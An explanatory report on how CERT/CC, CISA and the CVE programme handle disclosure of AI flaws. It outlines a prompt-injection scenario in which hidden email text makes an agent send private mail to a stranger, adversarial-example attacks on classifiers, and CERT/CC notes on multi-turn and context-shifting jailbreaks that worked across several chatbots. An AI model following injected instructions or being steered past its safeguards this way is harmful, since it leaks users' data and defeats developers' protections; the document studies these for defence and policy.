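# How Governments and Computer Emergency Response Teams Coordinate the Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities

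## How vulnerability disclosure is coordinated and why AI flaws fit it badly

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker privately about a security weakness and publishing the details only after a fix exists or an agreed delay has run out. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is the oldest organisation that relays these reports between the people involved, and has done so since 1988. Many countries now have a national response team with a similar job. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All of these organisations developed their methods for ordinary software. AI models are now part of ordinary products, and some people who find problems with a model report them through the same channels.

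The private stage exists because publication helps attackers as well as defenders. Publishing a warning before a remedy is available gives attackers a head start, but a developer who is warned privately and given no publication date is free to do nothing. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC reduces the process to questions that everyone who knows of a vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about it, who else needs to know, and when? The process ends when no one has anything more to do or anyone else to tell.

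### One ordinary report, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially crafted image file makes a photo viewer run an attacker's code. She reduces the file to the smallest one that still works (a proof of concept), notes which versions of the viewer she tested, and looks for somewhere to report the flaw. A well-prepared company publishes a contact address and its rules for researchers in a file on its website called security.txt.

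In their current guidance, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA and four partner bodies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK suggest that the company reply to the researcher within two to three business days. An analyst then opens the file, confirms that the viewer malfunctions, and works out which versions have the problem and how bad it is. Programmers correct the code, often in one place. The company sends the patch to the researcher to check and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in its products.

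Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a publication date and keep the weakness secret until then, under what is called an embargo. CISA and its partners accept that the date may have to move, but they warn against long embargoes because someone else may find the same weakness, and each additional person who knows about it could leak it.

Shortly before the publication date, the researcher and the company swap drafts of their advisories, the public notices that describe the problem and the remedy. The vulnerability receives a CVE identifier, a public serial number that everyone can use to refer to it. Other companies that build the viewer into their own products may get the patch early. In the ideal case that CERT/CC describes in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the company and the researcher publish together on the agreed day. Customers often take some time to install the patch, and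 until they do, attackers can exploit the weakness as easily as before, and many more people know about it.

### When a coordinator steps in

Many cases go wrong before that. In *What is Coordination?*, CERT/CC suggests asking for its help after about two weeks without a reply from the developer, even if the developer answered at first. In *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator*, CERT/CC explains that an inexperienced finder may also want guidance through the first few cases. A busy finder may want someone else to follow up with the developer. The finder and developer may also disagree, sometimes over whether the reported behaviour is reproducible.

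The other common reason is that too many developers are affected for one person to notify them all. CERT/CC distinguishes flaws in a software library, where one developer writes the fix and many others have to pass it on, from flaws in an internet protocol, where many developers have each written their own version and have to fix it themselves.

The coordinator CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the time. When it accepts a case, it tests the report, contacts the developer, and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact unless it negotiates another date with the finder. If the developer doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then normally publishes anyway. CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own site, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time. The process is voluntary,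 so CERT/CC can rely on little more than persuasion and the deadline.

### Flaw, vulnerability and incident

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. AI researchers needed a broader term because many problems with models have little to do with security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intends harm or any has occurred. Every vulnerability is therefore also a flaw. The paper defines an incident as a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

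Suppose an AI agent can read its user's email and send replies. A tester notices that it treats text in incoming messages as if the user had typed it. When a newsletter says "forward this to your colleagues", the agent forwards it. This is a flaw because the developer meant only the user to give instructions, though so far it is a minor one. The tester then writes a message with hidden text that makes the agent send the user's private correspondence to an outside address. The flaw is now a vulnerability, because a stranger can use it to get data he has no right to see. This kind of vulnerability is called a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. If a criminal sends the message to a company's staff and their agents send him the company's contracts, that is an incident.

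The label matters because it determines who will want a report of the problem. The developer should want one at every stage, a vulnerability coordinator will usually want one if the problem is a security weakness, and a regulator may not be interested until the contracts are gone.

### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

AI can also be used to find vulnerabilities. If an AI model reads the photo viewer's code and spots the image-file bug, the bug is still an ordinary software vulnerability with an ordinary fix, and the steps above suit it well. The strain comes from the number of reports. In July, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described how the volume of AI-assisted disclosures was overwhelming maintainers, the people who look after software projects. The same issue covered the White House's launch of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI helps to find.

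People easily confuse the two, and one case falls between them. AI products also contain conventional code, and a bug in the software that runs a model is a flaw in an AI system that a programmer can patch like any other. A good test is to ask what has to change. The old procedure works if the fix is a few lines of code, whether a person or a machine found the flaw, but it works much less well if the model's behaviour has to change.

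### Why a model's behaviour is hard to report and hard to fix

A malicious image file either makes the image viewer run the attacker's code or it doesn't, and one try often shows which. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and its reproducibility has to be expressed as a rate. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reports, accepts a prompt injection only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time.

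Some threshold is probably unavoidable, since staff cannot investigate every anomaly. But an injection that works 30% of the time falls below this threshold, and an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users can still expect about 300 successes. Low success rates also make reports harder to validate. If attempts are independent, an analyst who tries the 30% attack three times will see three failures about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and may close a valid report. Confirming a fix is harder still. If the developer's change has only cut the success rate to 5%, twenty attempts in a row will all fail more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so twenty clean tests are weak evidence that the problem is gone. On a hosted service, as Longpre and colleagues point out, the user may not be able to see which version is running, and the finder may be unable to reproduce the issue once the company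 has changed something.

AI flaws often have no exact fix, either. In November 2021, Dempsey and Grotto observed in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, that coordinated disclosure assumes the developer can use the quiet period to repair the product. For many attacks on machine learning, nobody knew how to do that, so the developer might be no better off "no matter how long the researcher holds off publication". Dempsey and Grotto advised limiting the damage and, in some cases, keeping the model out of use.

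A few months later, *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave figures on how hard AI vulnerabilities are to fix. In a competition to make image classifiers resist doctored pictures, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. It was trained on over a billion extra images, and doctored pictures still fooled it more than half the time. The brief also cited a known bug in GPT-3 that OpenAI left unfixed because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Defending against one attack may also make another easier. For example, a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank in a photograph may make it easier to trick the system into detecting a tank that isn't there. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that warnings should go to users and their security teams as well as to developers, since users would have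 to live with the weakness.

That conclusion still holds up, but their view that published attacks on machine learning are brittle, and so fairly safe to share, now looks weak. An attack on an agent that reads email is a piece of text that anyone can copy, and OpenAI's rule only makes sense if some such attacks work at least half the time. Hosting a model does help defenders. CERT/CC notes that providers of online services can often get a change to most customers quickly, so a developer can quickly block a particular attack text. However, blocking one wording leaves the underlying behaviour in place, and a developer cannot update a model that people have already downloaded and run themselves.

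It is also often unclear what counts as an AI flaw. A picture obviously should not run code, but it is much less obvious whether a chatbot has a flaw if it gives confident medical advice, or writes a cruel poem when a user asks for one. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". Finders can use this definition to argue their case, but it depends on the developer's own documentation, so a developer who defines the scope vaguely will have fewer flaws. The three researchers also proposed an adjudication process to decide which issues are valid. Organisers tried the idea at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention, where participants received documents that set out a model's intent and scope, prepared statistically valid reports, and took disputes to an independent panel.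 Outside that favourable setting, each company decides for itself what counts, and Longpre and colleagues found that Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme.

Dempsey and Grotto argued that existing disclosure policies already cover AI, because attacks on machine learning threaten the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, which computer security protects. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, still wanted those policies to name AI explicitly for the time being, because many readers would otherwise assume they excluded it. The claim that existing policies cover AI is sound for stolen training data or a hijacked agent. It is weaker for a safeguard bypass (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), where the user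 may simply receive the dangerous instructions he asked for, with no harm to anyone's data or system. Covering those cases requires a term broader than "vulnerability" and a recipient willing to accept the reports.

Finally, it may be unclear whom to tell. One company trains the model, another builds an application on it, and a third may host the result. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people reach through a website, a programming interface, or other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, version, access route and location to act on a report, but most report forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The same attack may also work on competitors' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would route reports by tag, so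 that Meta, for instance, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

These problems make each other worse. A flaw with no clean fix calls for a long embargo, but CERT/CC advises considering a shorter one as more parties become involved, because a leak becomes more likely. If several companies' models share such a flaw, there are reasons for both a long embargo and a short one. The July 2026 guide has no passage on AI models, so it doesn't resolve this conflict.

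### What a government can be in all this

A public body can enter a case as coordinator, as finder, or as the authority to which others must report. In the coordinator role described above, CISA offers to act as an intermediary, either supplementing a company's own disclosure programme or standing in for it, and runs a platform where all the parties to a case can work together. A government acting as coordinator depends on consent, because a finder who distrusts it can go elsewhere.

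Governments also find vulnerabilities themselves. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists CISA's own analysis first among the ways the agency collects them, and the UK and US institutes that test AI models find them too. So do intelligence agencies, which may prefer to exploit what they find. Governments use the equities process to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it. Dempsey and Grotto distinguish this process from disclosure itself, but intelligence agencies also help to write disclosure guidance. The NSA (2026), which gives its mission as supplying foreign signals intelligence, helped to write the July guide for companies that want to work with researchers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also helped, so researchers may reasonably ask who else will read the reports they send to a government.

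Reporting to an authority differs because the law obliges a company to do it. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires reports of incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A flaw that has not yet caused an incident can fall outside this duty, however alarming it looks. Under such a law the company reports to the state, whereas in ordinary disclosure an outsider reports to the company. The finder and developer then no longer decide the timetable alone. CISA and its partners note that regulators with their own requirements may help set the publication date.

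## CERT/CC and national response teams: handling reports about machine learning

CERT/CC published notes about weaknesses in machine learning before most people had used a chatbot, and in 2025 it coordinated reports about the safeguards of most leading chatbots. For each case, it publishes a short record of the flaw, the developers it contacted and any answers it received. These records are a good way to check how well a process built for ordinary software works for problems with a model's behaviour.

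### A university team with government sponsors

CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Defense Department. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), an institute report on disclosure cases with many parties, acknowledges funding from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. CERT/CC's 2025 notes on chatbots also carry the line "Sponsored by CISA" at the foot. A finder who goes to CERT/CC to avoid a government agency will therefore be dealing with a university team that government agencies fund.

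CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* lists the parts of the organization's original charter that its staff still consider central: helping security experts communicate, acting as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, researching the security of existing systems, and serving as a model for other response teams. The research task probably explains why CERT/CC once published a warning about machine learning that was not about a particular product.

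### How a case moves through VINCE

CERT/CC handles its cases on a web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Suppose the researcher with the malicious image file never hears back from the company that makes the photo viewer. She fills in CERT/CC's reporting form, and CERT/CC accepts the case.

Other companies may have built the viewer into their own products. If the maker cooperates, CERT/CC helps test the patch and tries to get it to those companies privately before the announcement. If the maker doesn't respond, CERT/CC still tries to warn those companies. Usually one or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends the maker and the researcher a draft of its vulnerability note, the public notice of the case, and asks for comments. It also assigns a CVE identifier if the case needs one, unless the maker has the authority to issue its own. CERT/CC can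 still decide not to publish at this stage.

CERT/CC's vulnerability notes have a fixed layout. CERT/CC describes the flaw, its impact and the solution, then lists each developer with the date it was notified, a status such as "Not Affected" or "Unknown", and its statement if it sent one. This layout suits a bug in a program such as a photo viewer, because the developer can check its code for the bug and users can fix the problem by installing a particular version. CERT/CC has to use the same headings when it writes about a model, and several of them fit poorly.

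### A warning about a whole class of models

In 2019 CERT/CC published a note on a malware detector from the security company Cylance. The detector relied on a machine-learning model, and researchers had found that they could get malicious files past it by appending text from a harmless program. According to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, the flaw did not receive a CVE identifier. CERT/CC did have a company to talk to in that case. On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published a note about the same general weakness, in which attackers fool a model by altering its input, and that note named no developer.

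In that note, CERT/CC warned that if a model was trained by gradient descent, an attacker who can influence its inputs can force it to make mistakes of the attacker's choosing. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's numerical parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces its errors on the training examples.

CERT/CC also stated the problem formally. Let *x* be an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and let *y* be its label. Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the expected value of a loss *L*(*f*(θ, *x*), *y*), a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Finding the best possible θ for a neural network usually takes too much computation, so training settles for a good enough approximation, θ̂. The attacker then looks for a second input *x′* that satisfies three conditions:

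- |*x′* − *x*| < ε, so the two inputs are almost the same
- *f*(θ̂, *x*) = *y*, so the model labels the original correctly
- *f*(θ̂, *x′*) = *y′*, where *y′* is any wrong label the attacker likes

CERT/CC's wording is a little too strong here because it lets ε be "arbitrary". If ε is tiny enough, the two photographs are practically identical and the network will nearly always give them the same label. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the necessary change is often too small for a person to notice.

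CERT/CC gave three examples of attacks on machine learning systems. An attacker who supplies an audio clip can choose the words that a speech recogniser will transcribe from it. A person wearing certain glasses frames can make a face recogniser identify him as someone else across many photographs. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on the road at a closed course. The attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. An attacker needs less effort if he knows something about the training data or the model.

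CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds deliberately doctored inputs to the training examples, and said this makes attacks much harder but not impossible. It also advised organisations to protect the model with the same layers of security as any other software. It warned against defences that only clean up the input or hide the information an attacker would use to work out how to change it, because they fail once the attacker knows about them. Two years later, in their brief for the Georgetown centre CSET, Lohn and Hoffman recommended that all machine-learning disclosures similarly emphasise mitigations over patches.

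The rest of the form had almost no useful information. CERT/CC recorded a severity score of 0 on CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10, but it had left every component blank, so nobody had calculated a score. A company that sorts incoming notes by severity would still have ranked this one last. The list of developers was also empty, because the advice was generic and CERT/CC had notified nobody.

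The staff explained the difficulty in their guide, under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?". The researchers who first described gradient descent might be interested in the problem, but another paper from them would not repair any system already in use. The companies that run those systems could act, but CERT/CC had no list of them and no easy way to tell whether a given product contained such a model, because companies rarely disclose which algorithms they use. A flaw in an internet protocol also affects many companies at once, but a coordinator has a much better chance of identifying them.

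The attacks weren't secret either, since researchers had been publishing papers on them for years. The note was useful as general advice from a respected source, but CERT/CC had no confidential period to manage, no fix to wait for, and nobody to negotiate with. The 2020 case is therefore weak evidence of whether a coordinator can handle a flaw in a particular company's model, and CERT/CC's later cases are a better test.

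### A dedicated team for AI

The Software Engineering Institute created an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, and Carnegie Mellon University announced it that November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reported that the team started work in August 2023 and was fully running by October. Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described its first months at the 2024 RSA security conference. The team concentrates on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations, so public complaints about chatbots were not its main concern.

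McIlvenny defined the team's subject broadly, to include conventional software bugs, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning such as those in the 2020 note, and flaws that allow joint attacks on both. A memory leak in the programs that run on graphics processors, for example, is a conventional bug that can expose sensitive information. The team's organisation is mostly conventional, with rules borrowed from ordinary incident response and a staff that includes system administrators and network engineers as well as machine-learning specialists. Its leader must be able to explain the technical side to the people affected.

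McIlvenny and Touhill's main lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and that the existing processes are mature and should evolve to support AI. But they also said that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system, that its complexity makes problems harder to sort and diagnose, and that the tools for finding them "aren't there yet". They wanted secure-development training designed for AI developers and attack tests throughout development. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

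Infosecurity Magazine reports these lessons without citing a case for any of them, so they are best read as the informed opinion of people six months into the job. In August 2024, Householder and other staff at the institute published a paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Longpre and colleagues cite it as extending coordinated disclosure to AI based on actual machine-learning cases.

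### Two notes on chatbots' safeguards

By early 2025 CERT/CC was publishing notes on safeguard bypasses in named commercial chatbots. The table below gives the dates for two of them.

| Note published | Developer | Date notified | Days until publication | Statement in the developer's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | OpenAI | 16 December 2024 | 45 | None |
| 25 April 2025 | DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Dated 27 March |
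| 25 April 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| 25 April 2025 | Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | None |
| 25 April 2025 | X | 8 April 2025 | 17 | None |

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes the January case, which looks much like an ordinary one. Dave Kuszmar reported that he could lead ChatGPT-4o over several messages from a harmless subject to giving instructions it was supposed to refuse, such as how to make weapons or drugs. CERT/CC notified OpenAI and published 45 days later, its default period.

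CERT/CC's staff also reproduced the bypass themselves several times in a row. ChatGPT deleted the message and displayed a warning that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. This suggests that a separate filter caught the message without stopping the model from replying, although CERT/CC did not offer an explanation. One way of carrying out the bypass did not require an account.

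CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability. It quoted a spokesperson who expressed appreciation for the disclosure and said that OpenAI was constantly trying to make its models more robust against jailbreaks "while also maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance". The same kind of trade-off made the image classifiers in Lohn and Hoffman's brief less accurate. Neither OpenAI nor CERT/CC said what had changed, so outsiders could not know whether the company had retrained the model, adjusted a filter or blocked certain phrases. Users had no new version to install. CERT/CC reported that its attempts at the bypass had succeeded, but did not report repeating the test after the fix.

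The best reason for having a coordinator is that one attack can work against many vendors' services, as the April case shows. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two bypasses, one again from Kuszmar and the other from Jacob Liddle. Both shift the context of a conversation so that the model stops applying its usual rules. Kuszmar's worked on eight services, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral AI, and Liddle's worked on all of them except Meta's. An attacker could use nearly identical wording on each service.

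A single developer that received either report would have seen a weakness in its own product and might have had no reason to warn its competitors. McIlvenny made this point in July 2026, saying in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other companies' models share it. CERT/CC judged the bypasses low in severity on their own but said that their reach across so many services increased the risk. It often turns down minor reports, so it may have taken this one because of the number of companies involved.

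Five developers had 50 days' notice before publication, Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC didn't explain the differences, which may reflect trouble finding the right contact or later tests that added another service to the list. A single publication date prevents one company's announcement from exposing the others, but it leaves the last company notified with the least time to respond. CERT/CC also listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both bypasses but included no entry for Microsoft, so readers can't tell when or whether Microsoft received a warning.

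DeepSeek was the only company with a statement in its entry. It said that the internal details its model appeared to reveal were hallucinations and that no real information had leaked. It considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. DeepSeek's status for Kuszmar's bypass is "Not Affected", even though CERT/CC names it as affected in the same note.

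DeepSeek and CERT/CC seem to agree about the model's behaviour. The company accepted that someone could get around the safeguards but denied that this was a vulnerability, a position that fits neither "Affected" nor "Not Affected". CERT/CC's definition supports its own view, since a bypass violates an explicit policy on what the model may produce. DeepSeek seems to have had a narrower definition in mind, involving leaked information or a fault in the system's design. CERT/CC published both views and left readers to decide between them.

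The other six entries have the status "Unknown" and no statement. In the solution section, CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it did not name them. A reader in May 2025 therefore could not tell from the note whether Claude or Gemini still had the weakness. The January note has the same mismatch, since OpenAI's entry has no statement although CERT/CC quotes the company a few paragraphs earlier. Perhaps these companies answered by email or through their press offices and never filled in the form on VINCE.

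Users who read the note about the photo viewer can install the new version, but chatbot users can only wait for the company to change the chatbot. The note about the chatbot bypasses is more useful to businesses that have built products on these models, because it warns them not to rely on the built-in safeguards alone. Developers that CERT/CC didn't contact can also use it to test their own models. But a description detailed enough for those readers also gives would-be attackers a good idea of how to begin. CERT/CC published outlines of the bypasses without the full text of a working conversation, which seems a reasonable compromise.

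### National teams outside the United States

The April note covers two foreign companies, Mistral AI of France and DeepSeek of China, and CERT/CC's notification list includes both alongside the American firms. National response teams mostly have a narrower remit. CERT-FR is the French government's team, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a similar role in Germany, and CERT-EU serves the EU's institutions. When the same wording works on American, French and Chinese chatbots, a finder could report it to several of these teams or to one coordinator willing to contact all the companies.

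In Japan, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) receives vulnerability reports. JPCERT/CC, the national response team, contacts the developers of affected software products, while IPA contacts the operators of affected websites itself. This arrangement dates from 2004, and it isn't obvious how it applies to chatbots. A company may offer the same model through its own website, as a programming interface and inside other firms' software, so a flaw in the model could count as both a website flaw and a software flaw.

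Japanese and Dutch agencies also helped CISA and the NSA write the July 2026 guide on disclosure programmes. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* describes the guide's audience as software manufacturers and online service providers, a group that presumably includes developers of hosted chatbots. But the guide lets each company set the scope of security testing, so a company can follow the advice closely and still refuse reports of safeguard bypasses.

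The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may bring national teams more AI cases, because it requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to report to these teams any vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The requirement doesn't give someone who finds a new safeguard bypass a better place to report it.

### Can an existing coordinator absorb model flaws?

McIlvenny and Touhill's answer was essentially yes, provided that the process evolves. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* argues that model flaws need their own process. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also sees fundamental differences between cybersecurity and AI security, and proposes an independent third party to oversee reporting of AI security incidents and advise the organisations involved. It lists several problems this body would face. Companies want to protect the intellectual property in their data and models, someone has to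 accept ownership of each vulnerability, and nobody yet knows what information a report needs for others to learn from it.

CERT/CC's notes support parts of both positions. The early stages worked on the chatbots without much change. Finders submitted reports, and CERT/CC reproduced the January bypass, warned the developers privately, and published on a schedule even when most of them had made no public statement. It also told a group of competitors about a weakness they shared, which no single developer was likely to do. None of these steps depends on how a model works inside.

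*Mind the Gap* lists ownership among the hard problems. CERT/CC could not solve it in 2020, but it caused less trouble in 2025, mainly because the product had changed. A classifier might be hidden inside a camera or a bank's fraud system, whereas a chatbot has a well-known name and a company behind it. The problem could easily return with products that businesses build on someone else's model, since outsiders often can't tell which model they contain.

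The process breaks down after notification. Vultron, the protocol in Householder's 2022 report, treats a disclosure case as a set of states, such as whether the developer knows about the flaw and whether a fix is ready. That is a sensible way to keep track of many parties if everyone can recognise each state. Longpre and colleagues point out that with a model there may be no clear difference between an exploited and a non-exploited state, and it is equally hard to say when a fix is ready. The note would read the same whether OpenAI's mitigation stopped the January bypass entirely or only made it less reliable.

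A possible improvement is for CERT/CC to repeat the test after the developer's change and publish the success rates before and after. The staff already run the first test when they reproduce a report. The figures would be imperfect, especially for a service that changes often, but readers would learn much more from them than from the word "mitigated". The status field would also have a clearer meaning, since a company could say it was affected at a certain rate on a certain date.

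CERT/CC can do much less about companies that don't want the reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge vulnerabilities specific to AI, and cites a case in which even major providers were slow to answer a report about a language system. CERT/CC had seen this before with connected devices such as cameras and household appliances, which it studied in 2014 and 2015. Its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* explains that many of the problems found in that study also apply to AI. Some of the device makers were small or new. Others had long experience in engineering but little in internet security, and went through something like the stages of grief when a stranger reported a flaw.

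The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because companies do learn to handle reports over time. But the leading AI developers aren't new to the internet, and Google and Microsoft have handled vulnerability reports for many years. The empty entries in the April note, including Google's, probably have more to do with doubt about whether a safeguard bypass belongs in the system than with inexperience, and CERT/CC has no power to settle that question for the companies.

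CERT/CC also has limited capacity. It already declines valid reports when it lacks the time, and each chatbot case may require tests on many services whose answers vary between attempts. Since July 2026 it has also been receiving AI reports through FLARE-AI, a shared form that anyone can fill in, and Carnegie Mellon University expects CERT/CC to be part of the reporting chain around the new federal clearinghouse. McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have gone unreported because people had no formal way to report them. If she is right, easier reporting will bring CERT/CC far more cases, and it may have to refuse a larger share of them.

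## CVE identifiers for flaws in AI systems

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each identifier contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2018-10055. CERT/CC numbered its 2020 warning about machine learning but did not give it a CVE identifier, and specialists still disagree about whether the kind of flaw it described should have one.

### How the programme works

CISA is the sole sponsor of the CVE programme. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, runs the programme. Most identifiers come from numbering authorities, which are organisations allowed to assign them within an agreed scope. A software company usually covers its own products, while a research firm may cover flaws its staff find in products that no other authority covers. There were 502 numbering authorities by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI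 Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, apply to all organizations that assign CVE identifiers. The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root has another authority assign the identifier within 72 hours. A company therefore can't keep a publicly known flaw off the CVE list by declining to assign it an identifier. If the flaw is still private and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the person requesting the identifier must use a dispute procedure.

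A CVE record needs only a short description, the type of weakness, a public reference and at least one affected product. Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, have traditionally added a severity score on the CVSS scale, a category from a standard list of weakness types (CWE), and product names in a format that software can match against a company's inventory.

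*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains the practical consequences of having a CVE identifier. The NVD accepts only vulnerabilities that have one. When US government regulations tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". Commercial scanners detect which version of a program a computer runs and look up the identifiers for that version. Security teams can therefore easily overlook a flaw without an identifier.

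### What would happen if machine-learning flaws had numbers?

Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, ran a thought experiment in which they gave a CVE identifier to a training algorithm and then to a trained model. They followed each through the six steps of vulnerability management. They left out bugs in the code of machine-learning libraries because the CVE system already handled those.

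| Step | Numbering an algorithm (gradient descent) | Numbering a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Work continues as before, but many academics now count as vulnerability finders | Much the same |
| Report intake | Severity comes out at 10 out of 10 | Most models score above 9 |
| Analysis | Nobody can list the products that use the algorithm | Analysts have a specific file to study, but it may have many copies and variants |
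| Coordination | The algorithm has no owner to notify | Nobody can list the products that use the model, and researchers may become less willing to share models |
| Disclosure | Researchers usually publish attacks without warning developers | The same conflict arises |
| Response | Scanners can't find the flaw, and the advice is general | Scanners still struggle, but the advice can be specific |

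Severity scoring is one example of how badly existing tools fit AI flaws. CVSS scorers assume the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can be part of almost any system. An attacker might reach that system over a network, automate the attack, and need neither a password nor help from a user. If the model steers a car, a wrong answer could cause a crash. Those assumptions give the maximum score, even if no confidential data is lost. CERT/CC had left the form blank for the same weakness, which gave it a 0, so the weakness could rank first or last on a company's list depending on the score used. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was at fault.

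One paper considered whether gradient descent should receive a CVE identifier under the assignment rules of the time. If other products depended on something that could not be used securely, the rules called for a single identifier covering all of them. MD5, a broken cryptographic algorithm, received CVE-2004-2761 this way. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the algorithm seemed to qualify. Several CERT/CC analysts thought it should instead be classed as a type of weakness, partly because many organisations require staff to fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly and no one had a fix for this one. The paper makes no recommendation.

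The example of a trained model is a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two popular object detectors. A trained model has a version and may stay in use for years, so it looks much more like a product. The advice can also be concrete, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools those is harder to make. Apple's CVE-2019-8760 may be a precedent. It concerns Face ID, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

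The drawback of assigning CVE identifiers to trained models was that every model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so each would have had an open identifier from release. Spring and colleagues expected this to add no more than several hundred identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 assigned in 2019. They were less worried about the volume than about customers having nothing they could do in response.

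Hosted chatbots have since removed much of the reason for giving customers a CVE identifier, because customers can't patch a hosted model. Nobody has to scan for the model either, because the provider knows which one it is running.

### Three flaws under the current rules

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. One is an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the other repeats CERT/CC's definition. A numbering authority may not refuse a flaw solely because it involves AI. If the authority can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier.

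CVE-2018-10055 covers a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In a buffer overflow, a program handles more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. The flaw affects particular versions, programmers can fix it, and products that contain the same faulty code share the identifier. The CVE rules apply to it as they would to a bug in ordinary software, such as a photo viewer.

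CVE identifiers also work for flaws in an AI product's conventional code. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* describes a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Atlas gave pages on OpenAI's own sites access to privileged browser functions, so an attacker who exploited another bug on the company's forum could read a user's browsing history. Upgrading to a newer version fixes the flaw.

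A prompt injection flaw that lets hidden text in an email make an AI assistant send private correspondence to a stranger meets the CVE definition of a vulnerability, because the user loses confidentiality. The identifier should go to the assistant, because its maker can fix the problem, for instance by having the assistant ask the user to confirm before it sends anything to a new address. The underlying model may remain just as likely to follow hidden text. Other assistants built on that model should get their own identifiers if they have the same weakness, since their makers could have used the model in a reasonably safe way but didn't.

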